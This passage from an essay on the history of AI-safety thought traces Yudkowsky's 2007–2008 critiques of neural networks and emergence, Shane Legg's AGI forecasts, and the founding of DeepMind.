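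With either, an auditor might discover that the algorithm used the addresses of people who were born or had lived in mostly poor areas.

In this example, testing is enough to show *that* the algorithm discriminates, and people need to read the model only to find out *why*. Testing works here because the bank can use ordinary applications, and the algorithm isn't trying to hide anything. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that a general AI would be a harder case, since it would have to act safely in situations that neither its designers nor its users had foreseen. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they had good reason to expect that the moves would tend to win. People would likewise have to verify what a general AI was trying to do, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggested that inspecting its design might make this possible.

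Readability depends on size as well as method. A decision tree is easy to follow with twenty questions but not with a million. A later MIRI article, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, quotes the mortgage passage and adds that deep learning tends to be hard to interpret. Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked for algorithms that were both powerful and transparent. Developers may have to choose between power and transparency if the most capable methods turn out to be the least readable.

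### Which steps depend on neural networks

A decision tree could have made the same mistake as the neural network in the tank story. It might have used a single rule, classifying a photograph as "tank" if its average brightness was below a certain level. Anybody who read that rule would have spotted the problem before the Pentagon did. Opacity therefore makes an error harder to find, but has little to do with why a system learns the wrong thing.

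The argument about smiley faces applies to any system that learns its goal from examples, and much of it applies to goals that people write by hand. Someone who tried to define a smile in code would also miss some borderline cases, and *Magical Categories* says that defining a concept directly is difficult for the same reason as teaching it. The need to preserve a goal isn't specific to neural networks either, since a hand-written AI could lose its goal by rewriting itself carelessly.

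Only the fourth step in the chapter's argument is specifically about neural networks. It describes how much people could find out about networks in 2008, when hardly anybody had tried to interpret large ones, and better interpretability would weaken it. But even if a network's makers could interpret it completely, they would only find out which goal it had learned. If that goal were wrong, they would still need a way to teach it the right one.

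## The objection to "emergence" and brain analogies, 2007 to 2008

In the chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky objected that nobody could make neural networks safe. Between August 2007 and November 2008, he wrote six posts on Overcoming Bias attacking the reasons people gave for expecting networks to become intelligent at all. The posts influenced many LessWrong readers' views of neural networks for years.

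The posts contain good arguments about what counts as an explanation. They also encourage readers to think that nobody would build a general AI without first understanding intelligence, which doesn't follow from those arguments and turned out to be wrong.

### "Emergent" and "magical"

In *The Futility of Emergence* (August 2007), Yudkowsky criticised people who explain intelligence by calling it emergent, meaning a property that a whole has but its parts lack. He called emergence "the junk food of curiosity" and suggested replacing "emergent" with "magical", so that "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a magical product of neurons firing". He thought the two sentences convey the same amount of knowledge, because neither helps anybody predict what a brain will do.

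He didn't mind people saying that one thing emerges from another if they went on to explain how. For example, a physicist can say that the pressure of a gas emerges from the collisions of its molecules, and then calculate that doubling the number of molecules in a box at the same temperature will double the pressure. The prediction comes from the calculation, so the physicist could make it without using the word "emerges".

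Some readers thought the word was more useful than that. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that calling consciousness an "emergent phenomenon" conveys more than calling it a "phenomenon", because it means the property comes from interactions among simpler things that don't have it. Another reader gave superconductivity as a good example of emergence. Yudkowsky replied that non-superconductivity was emergent too, and that this was the problem. But a single atom can't superconduct, so non-superconductivity in a metal isn't a property its atoms lack, which means the word "emergent" does rule some things out.

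The word "emerge" also ruled something out in the argument about AI. When Charpentier wrote in 1998 that people could expect memory and analogy to emerge from networks, he meant that nobody would have to program those abilities separately. Yudkowsky insisted that somebody would. But Charpentier didn't specify how large the network had to be, how to train it, or which ability would appear first. If a network showed no sign of analogy, he could always reply that it needed more layers. Yudkowsky's criticism applies to this lack of detail, though a vague prediction can still come true.

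### A revolt against Spock

In *The “Outside the Box” Box* (October 2007), Yudkowsky complained that everybody outside AI had the same "brilliant new revolutionary AI idea", neural networks. He called it a cached thought, after the computer memory that stores answers to avoid working them out again. He said people had been repeating it for three decades.

He was making a point about originality, and advised people to look for good ideas instead of new ones, because an idea's truth doesn't depend on how new it is. By the same reasoning, it doesn't depend on the idea's age or its popularity with amateurs. Networks were out of fashion inside the field, but neither the field's attitude nor the amateurs' shows much about what networks could do.

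He returned to the subject in *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (17 November 2008). He wrote that strangers who heard he worked in AI often asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems, as if one were good and the other bad. He blamed this on marketing by supporters of neural networks, who had "left out the math" and presented them as a revolt against Spock, the coldly logical character in *Star Trek*. They associated networks with freedom and flexibility, and logic with rigid control.

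Yudkowsky thought the mathematics was the interesting part of neural networks. He described a typical network as a system with adjustable numbers and smooth behaviour that improves by following a slope, which is how backpropagation works. Backpropagation seemed so obvious to him in hindsight that he would have guessed researchers took between five minutes and three days to find it after the perceptron. By his count they took 17 years, from 1957 to 1974, though counting from Minsky and Papert's book gives five years. He concluded that people should start work on Friendly AI early, even if AI was 30 years away, because simple ideas can take a long time to find.

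This post is much more favorable to neural networks than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that backpropagation works well "on a wide class of tractable problems". He compared networks to Newton and symbolic logic to Aristotle. He also called a network "more analyzable" than a typical logic program, although he called networks opaque in his chapter from the same year.

The two remarks are compatible because they compare networks with different things. In a logic program, a token such as "Human(Socrates)" means something only to the person who typed it, so the machine does little thinking that a researcher could examine. A network does more of the thinking itself, and a researcher can at least look at it. But a researcher can look at every weight without knowing what goal the network has, and Yudkowsky wanted that knowledge for Friendly AI.

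In another post from 2008, he pointed out that some networks are exactly equivalent to a standard calculation in probability. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, and then sees two independent symptoms. One is four times as likely in people with the disease, and the other is twice as likely. The odds become 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, or a probability of 8/9 ≈ 0.889. A single unit with the logistic curve gets the same answer if its weights are the logarithms of 4 and 2:

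f(1.386 + 0.693) = f(2.079) = 1/(1 + e⁻²·⁰⁷⁹) ≈ 0.889.

He suspected this was one reason such units often work well. So he expected a successful network to have a mathematical explanation, even if its makers boasted that they had no idea how it worked.

### What the failure of logic is evidence for

People often argued that decades of logic-based AI had failed and that researchers should therefore use neural networks. Yudkowsky called this the "Lemon Glazing Fallacy", after an imaginary alchemist who tries to turn lead into gold by covering it with something yellow. He thought the argument persuaded people only because they imagined just two kinds of AI, and that nobody would be persuaded to switch to one particular technique out of hundreds because another had failed.

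For example, if there are only two methods, logic and neural networks, and each is equally likely to be the one that works, ruling out logic raises the probability for networks from 50% to 100%. If there are 100 equally likely methods, ruling out logic raises the probability for each of the others from 1% to 1/99, or about 1.01%.

He gave examples that didn't fit on either side. Like neural networks, Bayesian networks run in parallel and can learn from data, but they also provably follow the laws of probability. At a seminar he had seen a video of a robot that learned to run in about a minute, using a network of roughly twenty neurons. Its builders had copied the network from biology, but they knew exactly how it worked, and each neuron had its own name and equation.

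A supporter of networks could reasonably have answered that failures can have a common cause. Suppose that 60 of the 100 methods require people to write down what they know, and the other 40 learn it from data. If the failures show that people can't write down enough, all 60 are ruled out together, and the probability for each of the remaining 40 rises from 1% to 2.5%. One reader made a related point in the comments, writing that many people used "neural networks" as shorthand for continuous calculation in general, and that the contrast with logic fairly described a big change in the field.

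Yudkowsky partly agreed. He had already argued in 2002 that hand-coding knowledge an AI should learn was a serious mistake, and in the 2008 post he expected old-fashioned symbolic AI to fall short of general intelligence even "on a computer the size of the moon". But he didn't think symbolic AI's track record proved this. Neural networks hadn't produced real AI in 30 years either, and he said that this alone didn't support any conclusion.

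### Minsky on connected figures

A commenter on the post, writing under Marvin Minsky's name, complained that Yudkowsky had repeated misinformation about *Perceptrons* from people who hadn't read it. The commenter said networks still couldn't tell whether the points switched on in a large grid formed one connected figure or several. The commenter conceded that there was no decent proof yet, but claimed that even a network with many layers would fail unless it had about as many layers as the grid had points, because tracing a figure needs a process that repeats and these networks have no loops. The commenter also accused connectionists of keeping quiet about such failures, perhaps because they feared losing investors.

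Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said the book was wrong. The example didn't surprise him, because whether a figure is connected depends on the whole picture, and most networks detected local features. He added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts."

In his reply, he mistakenly wrote that the proof about XOR didn't need extending to multilayer perceptrons, because stacking linear layers gives another linear layer. That reasoning holds for units that only add up their inputs. But a perceptron's units have thresholds, which aren't linear, so hidden units can let a network compute functions that a single layer can't, such as XOR.

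Minsky's estimate of the number of layers was also much too high. A network can first work out which "on" points are neighbours, then find which pairs are joined by a path of up to two steps by checking whether some third point neighbours both. From those it can find paths of up to four steps, then eight, and so on, instead of tracing the figure one point at a time. A grid of 100 by 100 has 10,000 points, so 14 doublings are enough, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384. Each doubling takes two layers, one to check every possible halfway point and one to combine the answers, so the network needs about 30 layers rather than 10,000.

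The network would be impractically wide, though, because checking every halfway point for every pair takes 10,000³, or a trillion, units per doubling. Training also might not find suitable weights, even though they exist. Minsky was right that connectedness is hard for ordinary networks, but this is a weak reason to expect them to fall short of human intelligence. People also struggle to see at a glance whether a tangled line is in one piece, and usually have to follow it with a finger.

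### Resemblance to the brain

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized the claim that a neural network would think because it was like a brain. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (June 2008), he compared this to the magical belief that pouring water on the ground will bring rain. He wrote that artificial neurons resemble real ones about as much as "a ball bearing resembles a foot". He thought expecting intelligence from a network's shape made no more sense than building a computer in the form of a little person and waiting for it to walk.

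He contrasted this with a chip that adds. Its designers can explain why it adds without comparing it to an abacus, and if it outputs 5 for 2 + 2, they can find the mistake and fix it. He argued that if people build a big, complicated network and it isn't intelligent, they have no particular step to fix, because their whole plan relied on its resemblance to a brain.

*Failure by Analogy* (November 2008) adds the example of early flying machines that flapped their wings like birds and failed to fly. The Wright brothers also looked at birds, but they could calculate the lift on a wing without assuming that their machine resembled a bird. *thinking is harder than you know*, a blog post by Keenan (2008), uses the same example and adds that helicopters fly without conventional wings, so perhaps an AI won't need anything recognisable as a neural network.

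Yudkowsky extended the argument to forecasts based on computing power. He imagined somebody who had never seen a brain asking why 10¹⁷ operations per second should be the amount that produces intelligence. Bostrom's 1998 upper bound was the same figure. Yudkowsky also suggested that brains might work well because of the enormous selection behind their design, and that evolution might have used neurons only because nothing better was available.

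He was right that one shared feature doesn't guarantee another. But a shared feature can still be evidence, and how much depends on whether it helps cause the result. Robin Hanson asked in the comments whether Yudkowsky was "just saying 'prefer better analogies'". Several better ones were available in 2008:

- Moravec didn't rely on a general resemblance. He compared the retina with programs that did the same job.
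- Bostrom's evidence from rewired ferrets pointed to general-purpose learning in the cortex, which is closer to a cause of intelligence than the shape of a neuron is.
- If the brain works because of the selection behind it, then training might be a substitute, since it also improves a design over many small steps. On this view, the networks of 2008 were unintelligent partly because they were small and had had very little training.

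None of these shows that backpropagation in particular would work. A later essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, draws on much stronger evidence. It cites the success of simple learning algorithms on fast hardware and the finding that some trained networks had developed internal representations similar to those in the matching parts of the cortex. Because researchers had examined the internal workings of both, a critic could no longer call this a surface resemblance.

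Another reader accused Yudkowsky of attacking a straw man, and asked which AI researchers thought that tossing neurons into a vat would produce a mind. Yudkowsky named Artificial Development, a company that had raised millions of dollars. But he also wrote that he had "nothing but respect" for people who understood that following a slope isn't magic, and for people who modelled neurons carefully in order to understand them. So his criticism applied to far fewer people than many readers may have assumed.

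### A world without addition

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (November 2007) combines many of these complaints in one story, which extends his earlier example of engineers who store every sum as a separate fact. In the story, people evolved the ability to add but don't know how they do it. Their calculators store sums that experts have typed in for numbers from zero to one hundred, and print an error message for 200 + 200. Experts think no machine will add as well as a twelve-year-old for at least a hundred years.

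The table of sums has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. Someone who understands addition needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying. With these, a machine can add 27 and 16 by looking up 7 + 6 = 13, writing 3, carrying 1, and then adding 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 to get 43. The same procedure works for numbers of any length.

The people in the story don't know this, so they suggest ways around the problem. Their ideas are parodies of real proposals for AI, but some of them would work better in the story's world than Yudkowsky implied:

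| Proposal | Would it produce a machine that adds? |
|---|---|
| Type in more sums | Only for the sums that somebody has typed in |
| Have the machine read sums on the Web | Yes, if it can find the rule behind them |
| Copy evolution | Yes in principle, since evolution has already produced people who add |
| Wait for computers as powerful as the brain | Not by itself, because a bigger table is still a table |
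| Scan a brain and simulate it | Yes, if the copy is accurate enough |
| Train a neural network without knowing how it adds | Yes, if its structure and training suit the problem |

The entry for neural networks is less speculative than it looks. In binary, the right-hand digit of a sum is 1 when exactly one of the two digits above it is 1, so finding that digit is the XOR problem, which Rumelhart and colleagues' network had learned to solve in 1985. Carrying takes an "and" and an "or", which are easier to learn. A team could train small networks to do these operations and chain them together to add one column at a time. But somebody would have to think of adding column by column, or the network would have to learn it in training, so Yudkowsky was right that the structure matters.

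He concluded that the story's researchers were avoiding the one thing they needed to do, which was to understand arithmetic. He compared their method to shooting blindfolded at a distant target, and wrote, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." His real-life example was the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks. Suppose a burglar and a small earthquake each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm on a given night, and nothing else does. If the alarm rings, the chance that there was a burglar is about 50%. If the owner then hears that there was an earthquake, the chance of a burglar falls back to 0.1%. Ordinary logic can't handle this, because adding a fact to a logical argument never removes a conclusion. Researchers spent years patching logic to cope with such cases, and Pearl's insight made the patches unnecessary.

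The story is good evidence that an insight can save a lot of work, but it doesn't show that every problem needs one. Yudkowsky chose arithmetic, which readers already know has a short and exact rule. Nobody knew whether intelligence had such a rule, and his complaint about "physics envy" implied that it didn't.

His rule about knowing in advance is also false if people take it literally. If 300 independent teams each have a 1% chance of success, each team should expect to fail. But the chance that at least one succeeds is

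1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Backpropagation gives every training step a direction, so training a network isn't much like shooting blindfolded. Researchers can also compare two networks on the same test and keep the better one, even if they can't explain why it did better. This answers the complaint in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* that a failed network leaves nothing to fix.

A later reader commented that Moravec and Shane Legg really did hold the view about computing power that *Artificial Addition* mocks. According to another comment, the line about neural networks "sort of anti-predicts the deep learning boom". People later argued at length over how much these posts predicted, but what happened is less disputable. A large language model is a neural network trained with an enormous amount of computing power on a great deal of text, much of it from the Web. Its developers combined three of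 the proposals in the story without first working out what intelligence is.

### Understanding the learner but not what it learns

Yudkowsky's posts treat "understanding how it works" as one thing, without separating how a system learns from what it has learned. People who train neural networks understand backpropagation very well but may understand almost nothing about the solution it finds.

Yudkowsky came close to this distinction in *Logical or Connectionist AI?* Someone at a conference had told him that Google's translation program was a triumph for the chaotic side of AI, because nobody on the team spoke Arabic and the program had learned to translate it from a huge collection of text. Yudkowsky replied that the team was using well-understood algorithms, so their ignorance of Arabic mattered no more than the Deep Blue programmers' poor chess. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research,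 who was also there, told him that the team had started with a true probability calculation and then moved a couple of steps away from it.

Yudkowsky was right that the program wasn't mysterious. But the example also shows that people can build a machine with an ability they lack and couldn't describe. If this works for Arabic, it might work for other abilities, and his argument doesn't identify a limit.

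Yudkowsky also accepted one way of building a mind without understanding it. When a reader of *Failure by Analogy* pointed out that a precise enough brain simulation ought to be intelligent, Yudkowsky agreed that such a project would eventually succeed. Its researchers would never need to understand the higher levels, provided they were willing to run flawed copies of people to find the errors. He thought the open question was which method would get there first, so his view was a forecast about timing. He had no general argument that understanding must come before success.

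The mistake was to treat a bad argument for networks as a reason to expect them to fail. By his own principle, whether an aeroplane flies depends on how it is built, not on how well anyone has argued that it will, and the same is true of a network. He wrote that when somebody builds a network and waits for intelligence, "nothing happens," and asked, "Why should it?" If nobody can answer that question, people have no good reason to be confident either way about whether the network will work.

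The demand for understanding makes more sense as advice about safety. One reader of *Artificial Addition* remarked that a random shot is at least more likely to hit than no shot. Another replied that general AI is a "William Tell target", after the archer who had to shoot an apple off his son's head. People might well hit something without understanding what they were doing, but a near miss could be worse than not shooting.

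## Shane Legg's forecast and the founding of DeepMind, 2006 to 2011

Shane Legg shared Yudkowsky's fear that people would build a very powerful AI before anybody knew how to make one safe. But he was much more hopeful about learning systems. He expected researchers to reach roughly human level in the 2020s by running learning algorithms, some of them borrowed from the brain, on much faster computers. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind to try this approach.

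Legg is a New Zealander who trained in mathematics and worked as a software engineer. He told Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview, that he formed his forecast in about 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to a 2023 TIME profile, he took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and he started a PhD in Switzerland in 2003.

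### An ideal agent and the limits of proof

Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had invented AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and gives longer programs less weight. It uses these programs to predict what would follow each possible action, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because doing this exactly would take infinite computing power.

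Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea into a way of measuring intelligence. An agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V,

added up over all the environments that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. The score depends only on what the agent achieves, so in principle it applies equally to a neural network, a logic program or a person. One weakness is that the length of a program depends on the language somebody writes it in. Legg told Patel that he never resolved this, and that he had come to prefer human intelligence as the reference point.

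In his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg also asked why attempts to turn such theories into working programs had produced only "a mere shadow" of them. He had partly answered this in an earlier paper, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, someone can write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the opposite digit. The predictor gets every digit wrong, although the second program is only slightly longer than the first. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be roughly that complex itself.

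He also proved that mathematicians can't find the most powerful predictors by analysis. A proof that a program can learn all sequences up to a very high complexity would also prove that the program is very complex, but a fixed set of axioms can't prove that any program's complexity exceeds a certain limit. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

These results apply to predictors that can handle every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences that take an extremely long time to compute. People can't do that, so a human-level AI wouldn't have to. But the results are a reason to doubt that anybody will derive a powerful AI from a short, elegant theory.

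In 2006 Legg thought he could extend this kind of reasoning to Friendly AI. Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* (2016) says that he sketched a proof that no AI could be proven Friendly, but that the proof turned out not to be solid. A reader of that post identified a likely gap. If nobody can prove that an AI is powerful, nobody can prove that it is both powerful and safe. But a proof of safety can assume that the AI is powerful. For example, a programmer doesn't have to prove that a chess program plays well to prove that it never makes an illegal move.

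### Computing power, rewards and the cortex

After his PhD, Legg moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. He spent much of 2009 learning about the brain, and on 7 December he published an updated forecast on his blog, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He first plotted the speeds of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and extended the trend to about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. A PC with two high-end graphics cards could already do about 10¹³, a tenth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

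Legg concluded that a lack of computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. More power would still help, because researchers could test ideas faster and use less efficient algorithms. His trend line was slightly too steep, since the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test did so in 2022.

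He then turned to how the brain learns from rewards. He thought it used a type of temporal-difference learning, in which a learner corrects its prediction of future reward by using the prediction it makes a moment later. The basic rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the reward the learner predicts from its current situation, s. The learner then moves to the next situation, s′, and receives a reward r, which may be zero. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. The part in square brackets is the prediction error.

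Suppose an animal repeatedly hears a tone, then sees a light, and then gets food worth 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let both predictions start at zero:

| After trial | Prediction at the tone | Prediction at the light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first trial, only the prediction for the light changes, because food follows the light directly. On the second, the prediction for the tone rises because the light now predicts food. Over many trials, the learner comes to predict food from the tone, even though food never follows it immediately.

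In the 1990s neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the prediction error. They fire when juice arrives unexpectedly, and once the monkey has learned that a signal precedes the juice, they fire at the signal instead. Legg's supervisor at the Gatsby Unit, Peter Dayan, worked on this connection. Legg reported that the evidence didn't yet settle which version of temporal-difference learning the brain used. But when he asked leading experts whether they would understand the brain's reward learning within ten years, they told him they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked.

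He knew the method well. In one chapter of his thesis he had tested a formula that sets α automatically, and it did better than standard methods on problems such as crossing a windy grid of 70 squares. Problems that small could not show whether the method would scale to general intelligence.

Legg called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack". He suspected that neuroscientists studying it wouldn't be much use to AGI designers for at least five years. He guessed that machine-learning researchers would instead develop a replacement for it within ten years, using deep belief networks or one of several similar methods. A deep belief network is a neural network with several layers, which researchers at the time trained one layer at a time on unlabeled data. Each layer learns to model patterns in the layer below, and the trained network can generate new examples like the ones it learned from.

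Legg wanted to take the overall plan and the reward system from the brain, and the part that models the world from machine learning. When a reader asked what neuroscience had to offer, he replied that the space designers have to search shrinks exponentially as hints about the brain's design add up. If each hint rules out half of the remaining designs, 20 hints leave about one in a million. This works only if the hints are right and independent. Most of his examples were about rewards, and he had admitted that the cortex was the harder problem.

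### How sure was he?

For ten years Legg had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In the December 2009 post he replaced the single date with a range. The most likely year was still 2025, the mean was 2028, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, challenged the 90% in the comments. He doubted that most people as clever as Legg who knew as much about AI and neuroscience would make similar predictions. If not, he wrote, Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement. Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together, and that the ones he had asked mostly gave similar estimates, though he admitted they were quite likely a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher with expertise in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed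 very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, adding that he didn't expect Tenenbaum's approach, cognitive science, to help much with AGI.

Shulman had the stronger argument. Legg had left only a 10% chance for all dates outside an 18-year window combined. In one survey from the 2000s, 26 contributors to a book on emerging technologies gave a median date of 2085 for AI equivalent to the human brain. They weren't all AI experts, but a gap of almost 60 years between their median and Legg's forecast is a reason for a forecaster to allow for being badly wrong.

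On 31 December 2011 Legg left the mode and mean unchanged and described the forecast as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. A curve of this type has a long tail of late dates. He didn't say how spread out it was, but the mode and mean are enough to calculate that. (The calculation is not Legg's, and it assumes that the wait begins at the start of 2012.) The mode is then 13 years away and the mean 16. For a log-normal curve with parameters μ and σ,

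mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 13

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 16.

Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 16/13, so σ² ≈ 0.138 and σ ≈ 0.37. The median is e^μ = 13 × e^0.138 ≈ 14.9 years, which puts it close to the start of 2027. Starting the count in 2000 instead reduces σ to about 0.27 but barely changes the median.

Legg gave a much wider range in a LessWrong interview, also in 2011. Assuming no wars or disasters, he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The log-normal curve implies about a 1% chance by the start of 2018 and more than 99% by 2050. The two medians are close, but Legg allowed for far more uncertainty in the interview, as Shulman had said he should.

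### No theory of Friendly AI in time

A few weeks before the December post, Legg gave a talk in London to about 50 people. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the final slide. Legg expected that by the early 2020s, desktop computers would run at 10¹⁵ operations per second, and researchers would have powerful algorithms related to deep belief networks and a fairly good understanding of how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times as fast as a desktop. But there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI". Wood worried that an algorithm that was almost human-level on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent on one of those supercomputers.

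In August 2009, in a post called *Funding safe AGI*, Legg wrote that the Singularity Institute seemed to want a single, centrally coordinated project to build a provably correct system. He thought that betting everything on one "highly constrained horse" would almost certainly fail. He suggested instead an organisation that would work more like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. Meanwhile, the organisation would develop general ideas about safety, and when one team started to make serious progress, it would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

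An advantage of this plan is that safety researchers would eventually have a real design to study. But it leaves much of the work until late, when there might be very little time and, by Legg's own forecast, researchers would still have no good theory to apply. It also assumes that people could make the winning design safe, which Yudkowsky had doubted in 2008.

In the 2011 interview, Legg called the question of whether to solve Friendliness first "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He thought people could usefully work on some of the theory, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" until they knew how a human-level AI would work. One reader objected that people could study a range of possible designs and check which were safe without building any of them.

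Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. When the interviewer asked about human extinction, Legg said the chance of it happening within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought too few people knew about the risks, but he also feared that once governments and large companies learned of them, they would secretly panic and start an arms race.

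Legg didn't expect the first human-level AI to improve itself immediately. He thought it more likely that its builders, who understood how it worked, would first scale it up well beyond human level. But if the AI were a neural network, they might not know what goals it had as they scaled it up.

### Hassabis and the Singularity Summit

Demis Hassabis was also a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, where he met Legg in 2009. He had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer, and then took a PhD in neuroscience because he thought it would be "crazy to ignore the brain" when building AGI. He explained his approach to The Kurzweil Library in *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), two days before he spoke at the Singularity Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in San Francisco.

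Hassabis wanted to find out which algorithms the brain uses, but had little interest in how its neurons carry them out. Silicon has different constraints, so a computer might run the same algorithm in a completely different way. He thought that trying to reproduce the brain's physical details would not lead to AGI for at least 50 years. One unsolved problem he cited was that machine learning had no good algorithm for getting from raw perception, such as an image, to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is. His team planned to use brain scans and recordings from single neurons to study how people do this, and then program what they found.

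He considered HMAX, a vision system that Tomaso Poggio had modelled on the brain, to be the state of the art. Krizhevsky and colleagues' win with backpropagation came two years later.

Legg, Hassabis and Hassabis's childhood friend Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. They met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Summit. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Yudkowsky had written less than two years earlier that he was "no fan of neurons".

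Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited the founders back the next day. He then invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*. The Economist's *DeepMind and Google* gives his share as £1.4 million out of £2 million, about the same amount at the exchange rates of the time.

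Safety doesn't seem to have been Thiel's main motive. He told the 2009 Summit that he most feared the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. According to LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby's book, he stopped investing in late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million.

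Concern about AI risk more clearly led Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to DeepMind. He told GiveWell (2011) that the Singularity Institute was the first group to alert him to the problem of Friendly AI. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund had joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, although people sometimes name him alongside Thiel as an original backer.

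The people most worried about AGI had therefore helped to start a company whose purpose was to build it. When Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for AI's capabilities, he said it was hard to judge. He accepted that the company had probably sped up progress a bit, but thought much of it would have happened soon anyway. He also said that DeepMind had made AGI safety more respectable. Safety work at DeepMind began slowly. The first safety researcher Legg managed to hire, in about 2013, would only do the work part-time because he feared that giving up other research would damage his career.

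### What Legg got right and wrong

Legg was right that learning would matter most. He had guessed that machine-learning researchers would build layered models that could do the job of the cortex, and large language models are layered networks that learn to generate sequences. Even AIXI, which combines a very good predictor with search and a reward signal, turned out to be a useful guide. Legg told Patel that developers had now built the predictor and could add the rest. In his thesis he had suggested testing a machine's intelligence by having it fill in missing words in a text, which closely resembles how developers train language models.

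He was also roughly right about the intermediate steps. At the end of 2011 he predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came close to this in 2022, about two years late. It was a single network that could describe images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but it didn't process sound.

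He was less accurate about how much neuroscience would contribute. DeepMind's Atari player used a form of temporal-difference learning, but computer scientists had also developed that method, and it worked without anyone settling which version the brain uses. Researchers largely abandoned training networks one layer at a time and built language models without discovering how the cortex works. Legg still uses the brain as a guide to what AI systems are missing. In 2023 he told Patel that language models lacked anything like the hippocampus, which lets people remember a specific event after a single experience.

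His mistake about neuroscience barely affected the forecast, because he had chosen 2025 long before he studied the brain. He told Patel that Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use them would become increasingly valuable, so people would probably find some. He said he had expected that in the 2020s researchers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. This explains what happened better than the account he published in 2009, but he gave it after the event, and the December post hardly mentions data.

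Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, moved towards Legg's dates. Legg told TIME that they had once thought his forecast "pretty crazy", and by 2023 both expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years. Legg also gave a 70% chance that he and others would solve the safety problem by 2028, which is far more optimistic than his Halloween slide.

He has since made separate forecasts for two levels of AGI. In an interview with Hannah Fry, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave a 50% chance that there will be an artificial agent by 2028 that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. His 2011 forecast also gave 2028, but that date now applies only to minimal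 AGI.

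## A research programme without neural networks, 2009 to 2014

While Legg and Hassabis were starting a company to build learning machines, the Singularity Institute was turning Yudkowsky's demand for proof into a list of mathematical problems, none of which was about neural networks. The institute's researchers asked how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, how it should treat mathematical facts it doesn't have time to work out, and how it could trust a rewritten version of itself.

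Distrust of neural networks explains some of these choices, but the researchers more often said they wanted to know what a solution would look like in principle before anybody had to build one.

### From a stable goal to a list of problems

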